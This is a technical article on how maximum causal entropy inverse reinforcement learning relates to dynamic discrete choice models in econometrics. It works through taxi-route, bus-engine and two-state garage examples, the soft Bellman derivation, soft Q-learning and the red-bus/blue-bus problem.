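Probabilities over routes also allow an observer to guess the destination of a cab that is still on its way. If it started at A and has reached B, Bayes' theorem gives

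$$P(\text{destination}\,|\,\text{route so far})\ \propto\ \frac{\sum_{\tau:\,B\to\text{dest}}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau:\,A\to\text{dest}}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}\;P(\text{destination}).$$

A cab that has driven west has only poor routes to places in the east, so the fraction is small for those places and they become unlikely destinations.

### A driver who chooses his luck

The derivation so far relies on every action having a certain outcome. That is a reasonable simplification for a road map but not for a bus engine. For random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies each path's weight by the probabilities of the transitions along it:

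$$P(\tau)\approx\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Ziebart and colleagues presented this formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can be badly wrong when the effect is large.

Suppose a main road always takes 20 minutes. A shortcut over a railway crossing takes 10 minutes if the gate is open, which happens one time in four, and 30 minutes if it is closed. The shortcut therefore averages 25 minutes. Let each minute of travel reduce the reward by 0.3. Compared with the main road, the shortcut gives $+3$ with an open gate, $-3$ with a closed one, and $-1.5$ on average.

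The formula gives the main road a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of $0.25e^{3}+0.75e^{-3}=5.06$, so the driver takes the shortcut 83% of the time, even though it is slower on average. The formula also implies that the gate is open on 99% of those trips, because the exponential gives the open-gate path far more weight than the closed-gate path. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes such an agent as choosing the next state by "paying" a penalty equal to the log of its probability. For this driver, the penalty for an open gate is $\log 4$, or 1.39 units, which is less than the 3 units an open gate is worth.

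Holding the gate's odds at their true values removes most, but not all, of the error. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the randomness of the environment. If the observer maximises the sum, the shortcut earns a bonus of 0.56 only because nobody knows whether the gate will be open, and the driver takes it 28% of the time. Counting only the entropy of the driver's own choices reduces this to 18%, the softmax probability for a difference of $-1.5$.

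### Deriving maximum causal entropy

The 2010 paper therefore maximises causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is given what the agent knows when he takes it. Conditioning on later states as well would use information the agent did not have. For example, learning afterwards that a cab passed an open gate makes it much easier to guess which road the driver chose, but that information could not have influenced his choice.

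Let the problem last from period 0 to period $T$. The observer looks for a policy $\pi_t(a|s)$, which may change over time, that solves

$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\bar f,$$

and whose probabilities sum to one in every state. The transition probabilities are known and fixed. Here $\bar f$ is the average discounted feature total in the demonstrations.

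The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier:

$$\Lambda=E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\beta^t\big(\theta\cdot f(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]-\theta\cdot\bar f+\sum_{t,s}\mu_t(s)\Big(1-\sum_a\pi_t(a|s)\Big).$$

The multipliers $\theta$ now act as reward weights. For a fixed $\theta$, the observer solves the same problem as an agent who earns $\theta\cdot f(s,a)$ each period, plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

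Define $Q_t(s,a)$ as the reward from taking action $a$ now plus everything the agent can expect afterwards, bonuses included:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)+E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k>t}\beta^{k-t}\big(\theta\cdot f(s_k,a_k)-\log\pi_k(a_k|s_k)\big)\,\Big|\,s_t=s,a_t=a\Big].$$

Changing $\pi_t(a|s)$ matters only if the agent reaches state $s$ at time $t$. Let $\rho_t(s)$ be the probability that he does, multiplied by $\beta^t$. The derivative of the Lagrangian is zero when

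$$\rho_t(s)\big[Q_t(s,a)-\log\pi_t(a|s)-1\big]-\mu_t(s)=0.$$

Dividing by $\rho_t(s)$ leaves $\log\pi_t(a|s)=Q_t(s,a)-1-\mu_t(s)/\rho_t(s)$. The last two terms are the same for every action in a state, so their only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. Calling their total $-V_t(s)$ gives the softmax policy:

$$\pi_t(a|s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)},\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}.$$

One step remains. By the softmax policy, $Q_{t+1}(s',a')-\log\pi_{t+1}(a'|s')=V_{t+1}(s')$ for every action $a'$. Everything the agent expects from the next period on is therefore worth $V_{t+1}(s')$, and the definition of $Q$ shrinks to

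$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

This is the soft Bellman recursion with $\sigma=1$, which Rust had obtained from Gumbel shocks. It takes the average over $s'$ outside the logarithm, so a lucky outcome is weighted only by its probability. The 2008 approximation instead uses $\log\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)e^{V(s')}$, which is why the open gate dominated.

When outcomes are certain and $\beta=1$, each log probability equals the reward plus $V_{t+1}-V_t$. Adding these up along a route cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V_0$, which is the 2008 formula with $Z=e^{V_0}$. The taxi model is therefore a special case, and the railway crossing does not affect its results. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects an earlier claim that this formula also holds for random transitions if the transition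 probabilities are multiplied in, and points out that the soft $Q$ must replace the reward.

A point where the derivative is zero need not be a maximum. Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is not convex in general when the policy is the unknown, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on the product of the probabilities of several earlier actions. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) instead solve for the probability of a whole sequence of actions, given the states revealed along the way. The constraints are linear in those probabilities and the entropy is concave, so the solution is a global maximum if some policy that gives every action a positive probability can match the features.

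### Backward, forward, compare

To find the weights, the algorithm repeats three steps from any starting value of $\theta$.

1. **Backward pass.** In the last period, set $Q_T(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)$ and take the log-sum to get $V_T(s)$. Work back to period 0 with the soft Bellman recursion, and store the choice probabilities.
2. **Forward pass.** Let $D_0(s)$ be the share of demonstrations that start in state $s$. Follow the policy forward with $D_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability of being in each state at each time.
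3. **Gradient.** Use these probabilities to compute the expected feature totals, then move the weights in the direction of observed minus expected features:

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta+\alpha\Big(\bar f-\sum_{t,s,a}\beta^tD_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,f(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

If the demonstrators turned left less often than the model predicts, the weight on left turns falls. With the three roads and $\theta=0$, all roads are equally likely and the expected distance is 5 miles. The observed average is 4.8, so the gradient is $-0.2$. A step of size one changes the weight on distance to $-0.2$ and the expected distance to 4.87 miles. The next step changes the weight to $-0.27$ and the expected distance to 4.82 miles, and the weight settles at $-0.305$.

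When $\beta=1$, this is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, provided there are enough demonstrations for their outcomes to follow the transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer show that, with discounting, it is the gradient of a modified log-likelihood in which a choice $t$ periods into the record is weighted by $\beta^t$. Rust's likelihood gives every month equal weight. The likelihood version also works for rewards that are not linear in $\theta$, such as neural networks, although the argument from matching features then no longer applies.

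The 2010 paper tested causal entropy on a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each liking or disliking the company of the others, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. The simulated agents were optimal planners with randomly varying horizons, so the data came from neither of the models being compared. Causal entropy consistently predicted their moves better than the version in which agents can accept a penalty in exchange for better luck. Researchers still build on the principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

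### Costs in seconds, or potentials

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues described the taxi weights as drivers' preferences. They wrote that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, and that the aim was to recover a "utility function" that could predict and recommend routes. They expressed the weights in seconds by fixing the speed on interstate highways at 65 miles per hour, much as Rust had used the price of an engine to convert his estimates to dollars. In these units, each road segment carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds in addition to the weights on its other features, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

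The mathematics requires less than this. Matching features guarantees equal performance whatever the drivers' actual weights are, as long as their reward depends only on the listed features. The 2010 paper is accordingly more cautious, saying that utilities in this framework "should be interpreted as potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions", meaning numbers that make some choices more likely than others.

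That paper also justifies the method purely as a way of making predictions. Suppose a forecaster knows only the average features, and the penalty for each forecast is minus the log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Maximum causal entropy minimizes the worst-case average penalty. For the three roads, its average penalty is 1.07 however the drivers split among them, as long as they average 4.8 miles. A forecaster who gave a 60% probability to the shortest road and 40% to the longest would face an infinite penalty if even one driver took the middle road.

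On this reading, a weight measures how much the highest attainable entropy changes when its constraint changes. With a weight of $-0.305$, raising the average distance by a hundredth of a mile would raise the highest attainable entropy by about 0.003. The weight describes what drivers want only under a further assumption about why their choices vary. Ziebart and colleagues' later review mentions that people may know things the observer does not, as in Rust's model, or that their choices may be intrinsically random. The method does not require choosing between these explanations. Gleave and Toyer, who treat departures from the best action as random mistakes, call the interpretation of the multipliers as reward weights "(somewhat) justified".

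Another, more practical reason to doubt the taxi weights is that they pool 25 drivers into what the 2008 paper calls a collective utility function, and the original 22 features included neither time of day nor weather. Ziebart and colleagues gave the example of a driver who avoids a certain road only during rush hour. A model that ignores time of day can account for those detours only by making that kind of road slightly less attractive at every hour, including at three in the morning, when the driver would happily use it.

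## One replacement problem solved in both frameworks

A manager who sees Gumbel shocks of scale $\sigma$ replaces engines with exactly the same probabilities as a manager who earns a bonus of $\sigma$ times the entropy of his choices. Rust's derivation and Ziebart's both arrive at the soft Bellman equation, which suggests this equivalence. A full proof also identifies what the shocks in one model correspond to in the other. The proof covers only how the managers behave, so whether economists and machine-learning researchers would estimate the same costs from the managers' records has to be checked separately.

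### The equivalence theorem

Both managers face the same states, actions, rewards $r(s,a)$, transition probabilities and discount factor. The manager with shocks maximises the expected discounted sum of $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and scale $\sigma$. The manager with the entropy bonus sees no shocks and chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise the expected discounted sum of $r(s,a)+\sigma H(s)$, where $H(s)$ is the entropy of his choices in state $s$.

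Both managers have the same values $V(s)$, choice values $Q(s,a)$ and choice probabilities, and every possible record of states and actions has the same probability under both. Kang proves this theorem for $\sigma=1$, and the argument works for any scale.

**With shocks.** Rust's assumptions give $V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$ and the softmax rule. Policy iteration for this model also relied on the fact that the chosen action's total averages $V(s)$ whichever action wins. To prove it, consider the probability density that action $a$ wins with a total of exactly $x$. Its own total must equal $x$ and every rival's must be lower, so the density is

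$$\frac1\sigma e^{-(x-Q(s,a))/\sigma-\gamma}\prod_b\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,b))/\sigma-\gamma}\big)=\pi(a|s)\cdot\frac1\sigma e^{-(x-V(s))/\sigma-\gamma}\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-V(s))/\sigma-\gamma}\big).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of choosing $a$ times the density of the best total. Knowing which action won therefore reveals nothing about how high the winning total was, and so

$$E[\varepsilon(a)\,|\,a\text{ chosen in }s]=V(s)-Q(s,a)=-\sigma\log\pi(a|s).$$

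This averages to $\sigma H(s)$ over the manager's choices, so the entropy bonus equals the average shock that the other manager receives by choosing well.

**With the entropy bonus.** Suppose the manager considers some other list of probabilities $q(a)$ in state $s$. Let $V(s)$ stand for the log-sum of his choice values and $\pi$ for their softmax, so that $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$. Substituting this into his objective gives

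$$\sum_a q(a)Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)=V(s)-\sigma\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when $q=\pi$ and positive otherwise, because $\log y$ is less than $y-1$ for every $y$ except 1. His best choice is therefore $q=\pi$, the softmax rule, and its value is the log-sum.

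Both managers' values now satisfy the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so their values are equal, and so are their choice values and policies. The probability of a record depends only on the starting state, the transition probabilities and the policy, so each record has the same probability under both managers, which completes the proof.

The two scales have to be equal, as the documentation for econirl points out.

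### A new engine and a worn one

The following example illustrates the theorem and is small enough to solve by hand. An engine is either new or worn. A new engine costs nothing to run and is worn by the next month with probability 0.5. A worn engine costs 1 a month to run and stays worn until it is replaced. Replacing an engine costs 2, and the replacement runs as a new engine in that same month, so it is also worn by the next month with probability 0.5. Let $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$.

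With a new engine, keeping and replacing lead to the same prospects for next month and differ only by the cost of 2. The manager with shocks therefore replaces a new engine with probability $1/(1+e^2)=0.119$, whatever the future is worth. The soft Bellman equations are

$$V(\text{new})=\log(1+e^{-2})+0.45\,[V(\text{new})+V(\text{worn})],$$

$$V(\text{worn})=\log\!\Big(e^{-1+0.9V(\text{worn})}+e^{-2+0.45[V(\text{new})+V(\text{worn})]}\Big).$$

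The equation for a new engine gives $V(\text{new})=0.231+0.818\,V(\text{worn})$. Substituting this into the other equation and dividing by $e^{V(\text{worn})}$ leaves a single unknown:

$$e^{-1-0.1V(\text{worn})}+e^{-1.896-0.182V(\text{worn})}=1.$$

The two terms are the probabilities of keeping and replacing a worn engine. They add up to one when $V(\text{worn})=-5.16$, which gives a probability of 0.616 for keeping and 0.384 for replacing.

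| | New engine | Worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ of keeping | −4.118 | −5.644 |
| $Q$ of replacing | −6.118 | −6.118 |
| $V$ | −3.991 | −5.160 |
| Probability of replacement | 0.119 | 0.384 |
| Average shock when he keeps it | 0.127 | 0.484 |
| Average shock when he replaces it | 2.127 | 0.958 |
| Average shock over all choices (entropy) | 0.365 | 0.666 |

The manager with the entropy bonus can reach the same numbers without Gumbel variables or log-sums. For a new engine, he picks the replacement probability $x$ that maximises $-2x$ plus the entropy of the choice, which is again 0.119. For a worn engine he can simply try different probabilities $y$. Each one fixes his average reward and how soon he has a new engine again, so two linear equations give its value:

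| Probability $y$ of replacing a worn engine | Value with a worn engine |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10.00 |
| 0.300 | −5.28 |
| 0.384 | −5.16 |
| 0.500 | −5.36 |
| 1 | −10.43 |

The best probability is 0.384. The divergence formula also accounts for the shortfall at other probabilities. At 0.3, the manager loses 0.015 in every worn month and can expect about 8 such months after discounting, so the total loss is 0.12.

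An observer who sees only the engines and the decisions can't tell the two managers apart. Suppose the manager keeps a new engine, keeps it again the next month when it is worn, and replaces it the month after. Under both models, this sequence has probability $0.881\times0.5\times0.616\times0.384$, or 10.4%.

The shocks strongly affect this manager's decisions. Without shocks or a bonus, his best policy would be never to replace an engine, because running a worn engine forever costs 10 in discounted terms and replacing it once costs 10.18. With shocks, a manager who starts with a worn engine incurs visible costs of 11.10 but collects shocks worth 5.94, which gives the $-5.16$ in the table. His visible costs are 1.10 higher than if he never replaced an engine, because he replaces engines in months when the shocks favor it.

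The match also depends on using causal entropy. If the entropy bonus also covered the randomness of engine wear, every action except keeping a worn engine would earn an extra $\log 2=0.69$, and the model would predict that he replaces worn engines in 60% of months instead of 38%.

### Shocks that do not average zero

Many authors use the plain Gumbel distribution $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$, whose mean is Euler's constant, 0.577. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) uses this distribution, so the constant appears in its soft Bellman equation.

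If every shock has mean $\mu$, the manager gains $\mu$ a month on average whatever he does. His values $V$ rise by $\mu/(1-\beta)$ and his choice values $Q$ rise by $\beta\mu/(1-\beta)$ for every action, so the choice probabilities don't change. In the example, the plain distribution raises both values of $V$ by 5.77, to 1.78 for a new engine and 0.61 for a worn one. These values are positive although every visible reward is zero or negative, so their level has little meaning on its own.

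This relies on the shocks arriving for the same number of periods whatever the agent does. A taxi trip, for example, ends when the cab reaches its destination. If each junction brings a shock with mean 0.577 and the shocks stop on arrival, a route with ten extra junctions gains 5.77 in utility just for being longer. In such problems, the models agree only if the shocks have a mean of zero. If the mean differs between actions, the difference acts as part of the reward.

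### Soft Q-learning

Engineers also use the entropy bonus when they already know the reward and want a machine to learn how to earn it. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a common reinforcement learning method. The machine keeps an estimate of every $Q(s,a)$. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward and reaches state $s'$, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward plus $\beta\max_b Q(s',b)$.

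The estimates converge only if the machine keeps trying every action in every state. If it always takes the action that currently looks best, it may stop trying the others while its estimates of them are still wrong. The usual remedy is to make it act at random some of the time.

In 2017 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues proposed soft Q-learning, which, as Rawat and Rust explain, adds the entropy bonus to the reward so that the best policy itself takes every action with positive probability. The update becomes

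$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma\log\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)/\sigma}-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Suppose a machine running the two-state garage this way has already reached the right values and keeps a new engine. If the engine is still new next month, the target is $0.9\times(-3.991)=-3.592$, and if it is worn, the target is $-4.644$. These average to the correct $Q$, $-4.118$, so the corrections cancel out over time. But each update still moves the estimate, so the step size $\alpha$ has to shrink. A step of $1/t$ at the $t$-th update shrinks slowly enough for the estimates to converge.

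By the equivalence theorem, this machine ends up replacing worn engines in 38% of months, the same rate as a manager with Gumbel shocks. An economist could therefore use soft Q-learning to solve the inner loop of NFXP from simulated months. Newton's method is far faster with 90 mileage bins, but learning from samples becomes attractive when there are too many states to list.

Rawat and Rust credit soft Q-learning with resolving the tension between exploring and earning rewards, but it does so by changing the problem. A company that cares only about visible costs would not want a machine that incurs costs of 11.10 when 10 is possible. The company can lower $\sigma$, which in Rust's model was part of the description of Zurcher rather than a setting to adjust. At $\sigma=0.1$ the machine replaces worn engines in only 13% of months, but it also learns about replacement more slowly.

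### Whether the estimators agree too

Rust's likelihood gives every month equal weight, while the causal-entropy method discounts later months, so two researchers could accept the same model of behaviour and still estimate different costs. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that the two methods "are equivalent", but this is true only under some conditions.

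Let the reward be $\theta\cdot f(s,a)$ with $\sigma=1$. Differentiating the log of the softmax rule shows that a single decision contributes

$$\nabla\log\pi(a|s)=f(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\nabla V(s')-\nabla V(s)$$

to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Here $\nabla V(s)$ is the list of discounted feature totals that the model expects from state $s$ onwards. Now give month $t$ a weight $w_t$ and average over many records whose transitions follow $p$. The gradient is

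$$\sum_t w_t\,E\big[f(s_t,a_t)+\beta\nabla V(s_{t+1})-\nabla V(s_t)\big].$$

If $w_t=\beta^t$, the future term of each month cancels against the last term of the next. What remains is

$$E\Big[\sum_t\beta^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]-E\big[\nabla V(s_0)\big],$$

or observed minus expected feature totals. This is the causal-entropy gradient. With equal weights, the cancellation is incomplete and a term $-(1-\beta)\nabla V(s_t)$ survives for every month. Rust's estimates therefore depend on what the model expects from every state the buses visited, while the causal-entropy estimates depend only on what it expects from the states where the records begin.

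The two-state garage can test this. Suppose the records are long and each starts with a new engine. The manager never replaces a new engine and replaces a worn one in half of all months. An analyst knows that a worn engine costs 1 a month to run and wants to estimate the replacement cost. No single replacement cost fits both frequencies, so the analyst has to compromise.

At a trial replacement cost of 2, the expected number of discounted replacements per record is 2.839, and the observed number is 2.903. Because a replacement enters the reward with a minus sign, the causal-entropy gradient is the expected number minus the observed number, or $-0.064$. Summing each decision's contribution to the gradient with discounted weights also gives $-0.064$, and both methods estimate the replacement cost at 1.96. With equal weights, the estimate is 1.83. Discounting gives more weight to months with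 a new engine (42% of the total, compared with 33% under equal weights), and this manager never replaces the engine in those months.

If the model were right, both estimates would converge on the true cost as records accumulated. The difference matters when the model is wrong, as it always is to some degree, or when data are scarce. Discounting also discards information, since at $\beta=0.9$ a decision in month 50 counts only about half a per cent as much as one in month 0.

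The weights hardly matter for Zurcher's buses. With $\beta=0.9999$, the last month of a 118-month record still has a weight of 0.988. The more serious problem is that the records end long before Zurcher's effective horizon in the model, which is 10,000 months. An analyst who compared the replacements in a record with all those expected under the model would be comparing ten years of replacements with more than 800 years of them. To match features properly, the analyst would have to add the totals expected after the last month to the observed totals. Rust's likelihood avoids this because it uses the probability of each decision given the mileage at the time.

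Chance can also make the estimates differ. If engines in a small sample happen to wear out sooner than usual, the observed totals contain more worn months than the model predicts. Feature matching uses this excess as evidence about the manager's preferences, whereas the likelihood uses only his choices given the observed states.

The literature often passes over these conditions. In their appendix, Sanghvi and colleagues average over the expert's true distribution of records and weight the log-likelihood by the discount factor. They then set that factor to one to compare the methods, which removes the difference in weights. Rawat and Rust present the discounted gradient as if it matched a likelihood with equal weights, but the garage example shows that it need not.

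Researchers can also start directly from the likelihood. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng (2022) alternates one step of policy improvement with one step of likelihood ascent, so the inner loop never has to finish. With a linear reward, the result corresponds to the maximum-entropy solution.

### Herders, robots and a link found several times

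Economists and machine-learning researchers worked on the same equations for years before anyone connected them. An early proof of the connection appeared in *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (Ermon, Xue and colleagues, 2015), a study of East African herders who move their livestock between pastures and water sources as conditions change. The researchers wanted to know what herders look for, so that governments could predict how herders would respond to drought or new rules on land access.

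They treated this as an inverse reinforcement learning problem but solved it with a dynamic discrete choice model, and proved that such models generalise maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The formula for taxi routes covers only deterministic outcomes without discounting, whereas a dynamic discrete choice model can include random outcomes, discounting and other kinds of shock. They developed a faster learning algorithm to fit the model to three years of herders' movements in Ethiopia, using satellite and survey data. The model considerably outperformed the alternatives.

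Sharma and colleagues, who approached the link from robotics, noticed that the economists' recursion is the same as the one in Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, where it comes from information theory instead of from shocks. They were mainly interested in the practical consequence that, if the models are the same, Hotz and Miller's shortcut of estimating choice probabilities directly from the data should also work for robots. On standard test problems, the shortcut was up to five times as fast as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the recovered rewards were just as good.

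Sanghvi and colleagues, three of whom had written the 2017 paper, extended the comparison to four methods: NFXP, causal entropy, Hotz and Miller's estimator, and NPL. They showed that all four maximise the same kind of likelihood and differ in which policy they use to calculate future values.

Hotz and Miller's method and NPL were much faster than the causal-entropy method, and their advantage tended to grow with the size of the problem. On a 64-by-64 grid, the causal-entropy method took 10,699 seconds, NPL took 341 and Hotz and Miller's method took 104. But in a test world where three features described every square, the causal-entropy method did well with few demonstrations, because a few trips are enough to estimate three totals. The faster methods did poorly there until they had more demonstrations, because they require estimates of the expert's behavior in individual states. In two other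 worlds, where the features were less helpful, all the methods did badly with little data and about equally well with plenty.

The 2021 paper says it is, to its authors' knowledge, the first to make explicit connections between these methods. That is fair for the four methods taken together, but the paper does not cite the herder study, which had proved a closely related result six years earlier. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 paper that again derived the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks.

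*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) starts from the equivalence and develops a single theory of statistical inference for both models. The theory is meant to combine the flexible reward functions of machine learning with the reliable measures of uncertainty that economists expect. Earlier flexible methods lacked such measures.

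### Other shocks, other bonuses

Entropy is the right bonus only for Gumbel shocks. For shocks with some other distribution, let $B(q)$ be the largest average shock that a manager can collect in a state while choosing each action $a$ with probability $q(a)$. He can find his best rule in two stages, by choosing the probabilities and then assigning actions to months so as to collect the best shocks. His problem in each state is therefore

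$$\max_q\ \sum_a q(a)\,Q(s,a)+B(q).$$

Every shock distribution has its own bonus $B$, which machine-learning researchers call a regulariser. For Gumbel shocks, $B$ is $\sigma$ times the entropy.

Suppose instead that the difference between the shocks to replacing and keeping is uniform between $-k$ and $k$. A manager who wants to replace engines in a fraction $q$ of months picks the months when this difference is largest, and the shocks he collects average $kq(1-q)$ per month. The bonus is therefore quadratic in $q$, and the probability of replacement rises linearly with the difference between the choice values until it reaches 0 or 1, when one action is better by $k$.

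With $k=3.14$, the shock difference has the same standard deviation as in the Gumbel example. At the same costs, this manager replaces 18.2% of new engines and 41.4% of worn ones each month, compared with 11.9% and 38.4% with Gumbel shocks. An analyst who wrongly assumed Gumbel shocks would infer from the 18.2% replacement rate that a replacement costs 1.50, a quarter less than the true cost of 2. Using the maximum-entropy model instead would not correct this error, because the entropy bonus has the Gumbel assumption built in.

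Shocks that persist from month to month cause a different kind of failure. Suppose half of all engines have a lasting hidden fault. A manager who knows which engines have it replaces a worn engine with probability 0.6 if it is faulty and 0.168 if it is not. In the first worn month he replaces 38.4% of engines, as in the original example. The engines he keeps are more likely to be sound, so he replaces only 30.8% of them in the second month and 24.9% of the remainder in the third. A manager with an entropy bonus who sees only "new" and "worn" would replace 38.4% every month. No reward on these two states can reproduce the decline, because conditional independence no longer holds.

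The analyst could add the number of months since the engine became worn to the state. The model would then fit the falling replacement rate, but its estimates would wrongly imply that the rate falls because engines become cheaper to run, relative to replacement, the longer they have been worn. Economists who suspect persistent shocks usually model them explicitly instead. Rawat and Rust describe methods that average over the possible hidden histories, an approach they call burdensome, and Bayesian methods from 2009 that simulate the hidden shocks together with the unknown costs and can also relax the Gumbel assumption.

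## Duplicate options and the meaning of random choice

Suppose half the commuters in a town drive and the other half take a red bus. The bus company then paints every other bus blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive and about a quarter should take each kind of bus. The logit formula instead predicts a third for each option, which means a third of the drivers switch to the bus after the repainting. In that formula, the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the values of those two options, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The red bus therefore stays as popular as the car, and the blue bus is as popular as the red one.

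Economists call the difficulty with duplicate options the red bus and blue bus problem. Hidden shocks, an entropy bonus, mistakes and a reluctance to gather information can each produce logit shares. These explanations of random choice can fit the same records, but it helps to separate them because they do not all imply the same result when someone adds a copy of an existing option.

### A second replacement bay

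In the two-state garage, the manager replaces 38.4% of worn engines each month, at a cost of 2 each. Suppose the garage opens a second bay where replacing a worn engine costs the same and works equally well.

| Worn engine | One bay | Second bay for one month | Second bay for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of replacement | 0.384 | 0.555 | 0.509 |
| $V$ | −5.16 | −4.84 | −2.90 |
| Expected visible costs | 11.10 | 11.15 | 11.35 |

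The middle column holds the values of all later months fixed. If the second bay stays open, the replacement probability falls to 0.509, because a worn engine is less bad to have when the extra option will still be there next month. In both cases $V$ rises while the garage's bills go up.

The shock and entropy accounts both imply these numbers. With Gumbel shocks, the second bay has its own shock, so the manager takes the best of three draws instead of two. With an entropy bonus, he can choose between the bays by coin toss whenever he replaces an engine, which adds $\log 2 = 0.69$ to his entropy at no extra cost. Either way, the second bay has the same effect as cutting the cost of replacing a worn engine from 2 to 1.31.

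How an analyst records actions can therefore change an estimated cost. Suppose one analyst records every replacement as "replace", while another treats replacements in two equally used bays as separate actions. From the same decisions, the second analyst infers a replacement cost that is $0.69\sigma$ higher. For Rust's newer buses, $RC$ would rise from 11.73 to 12.42. Setting $RC$ equal to the actual bill of $9,499 converts the estimates to dollars, so each unit would be worth less, and the estimated rise in monthly operating cost would fall from $3.91 to $3.69 per 5,000 miles. This change is well within the standard error, but the effect grows with the number of duplicate actions.

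The usual remedy is to let similar options share part or all of their shock, as in the nested logit model. If both bays have exactly the same shock, adding the second leaves the probability at 0.384. To use this remedy, the analyst has to decide in advance which options are copies.

### Four explanations of the randomness

In Rust's account, the shocks are things the manager knows about, so the value of a second bay depends on how the bays operate. If they fill up independently, the second is useful because it may be free when the first is not, and the higher replacement rate and higher $V$ may both be right. If they depend on the same crew and the same stock of engines, the second adds no value. The logit model gets this second case wrong because it always gives each listed action an independent shock.

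Rawat and Rust prefer to explain random choice by hidden utility rather than a taste for randomness, writing that "it is not clear why individuals should care about the entropy" of their policy. A manager wants buses that run, and tossing a coin to choose between identical bays doesn't help with that. The entropy bonus might be defended as a form of hedging. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, mention that people who dislike unknown odds may randomise as a hedge, and can then act as if they were maximising expected utility plus entropy. This defence doesn't apply to a manager who knows that two bays are identical, because there is no risk to hedge between them.

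In later work, Ziebart and colleagues treat the probabilities as a measure of the observer's ignorance, with a worst-case guarantee that holds however the manager makes decisions. When the second bay adds a third label, a forecaster who doesn't know that two of the labels mean the same thing has good reason to spread the forecast over all three, but one who does know should forecast only "keep" and "replace". New records also limit the error from the duplicate label, because feature matching adjusts the weight on replacements to reproduce their actual number.

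A third possibility, assumed in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, is that the manager makes mistakes. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced this method in 2007. The analyst multiplies a prior distribution over possible rewards by the likelihood of the observed choices and draws samples from the resulting posterior. The spread of the samples shows how uncertain the reward remains given the data. Ramachandran and Amir also found that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to picking the most probable reward under a particular prior that favours rewards that are mostly zero.

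Like the action-based model of taxi routes, this method applies the softmax rule to the ordinary $Q$ rather than the soft one, as Rawat and Rust point out. The expert plans as if he will always take the best action in future, but he sometimes takes a worse one. In the garage, the ordinary $Q$ of a worn engine is $-10$ for keeping it and $-10.18$ for replacing it, so he replaces it 45.5% of the time. A second bay raises this to 62.5%. His planned value stays at $-10$ because duplicating an option doesn't change the maximum, but his actual expected costs rise from 11.25 to 11.56 because he chooses the worse action more often.

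This is a natural model of slips, which real demonstrations do contain. Whether duplicate options cause more slips depends on how the slips happen. People click on the wrong line of a menu more often when it has more wrong lines, but having a second bay does not make them misjudge an engine more often.

Rawat and Rust consider the soft $Q$ more consistent because it accounts for future shocks. This holds only if the shocks are part of what the agent wants. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, observe that the agent in the standard model expects to gain from future shocks, which makes little sense if the shocks are mistakes. An analyst who interprets them as mistakes should therefore not use the soft Bellman equation to describe how the manager plans.

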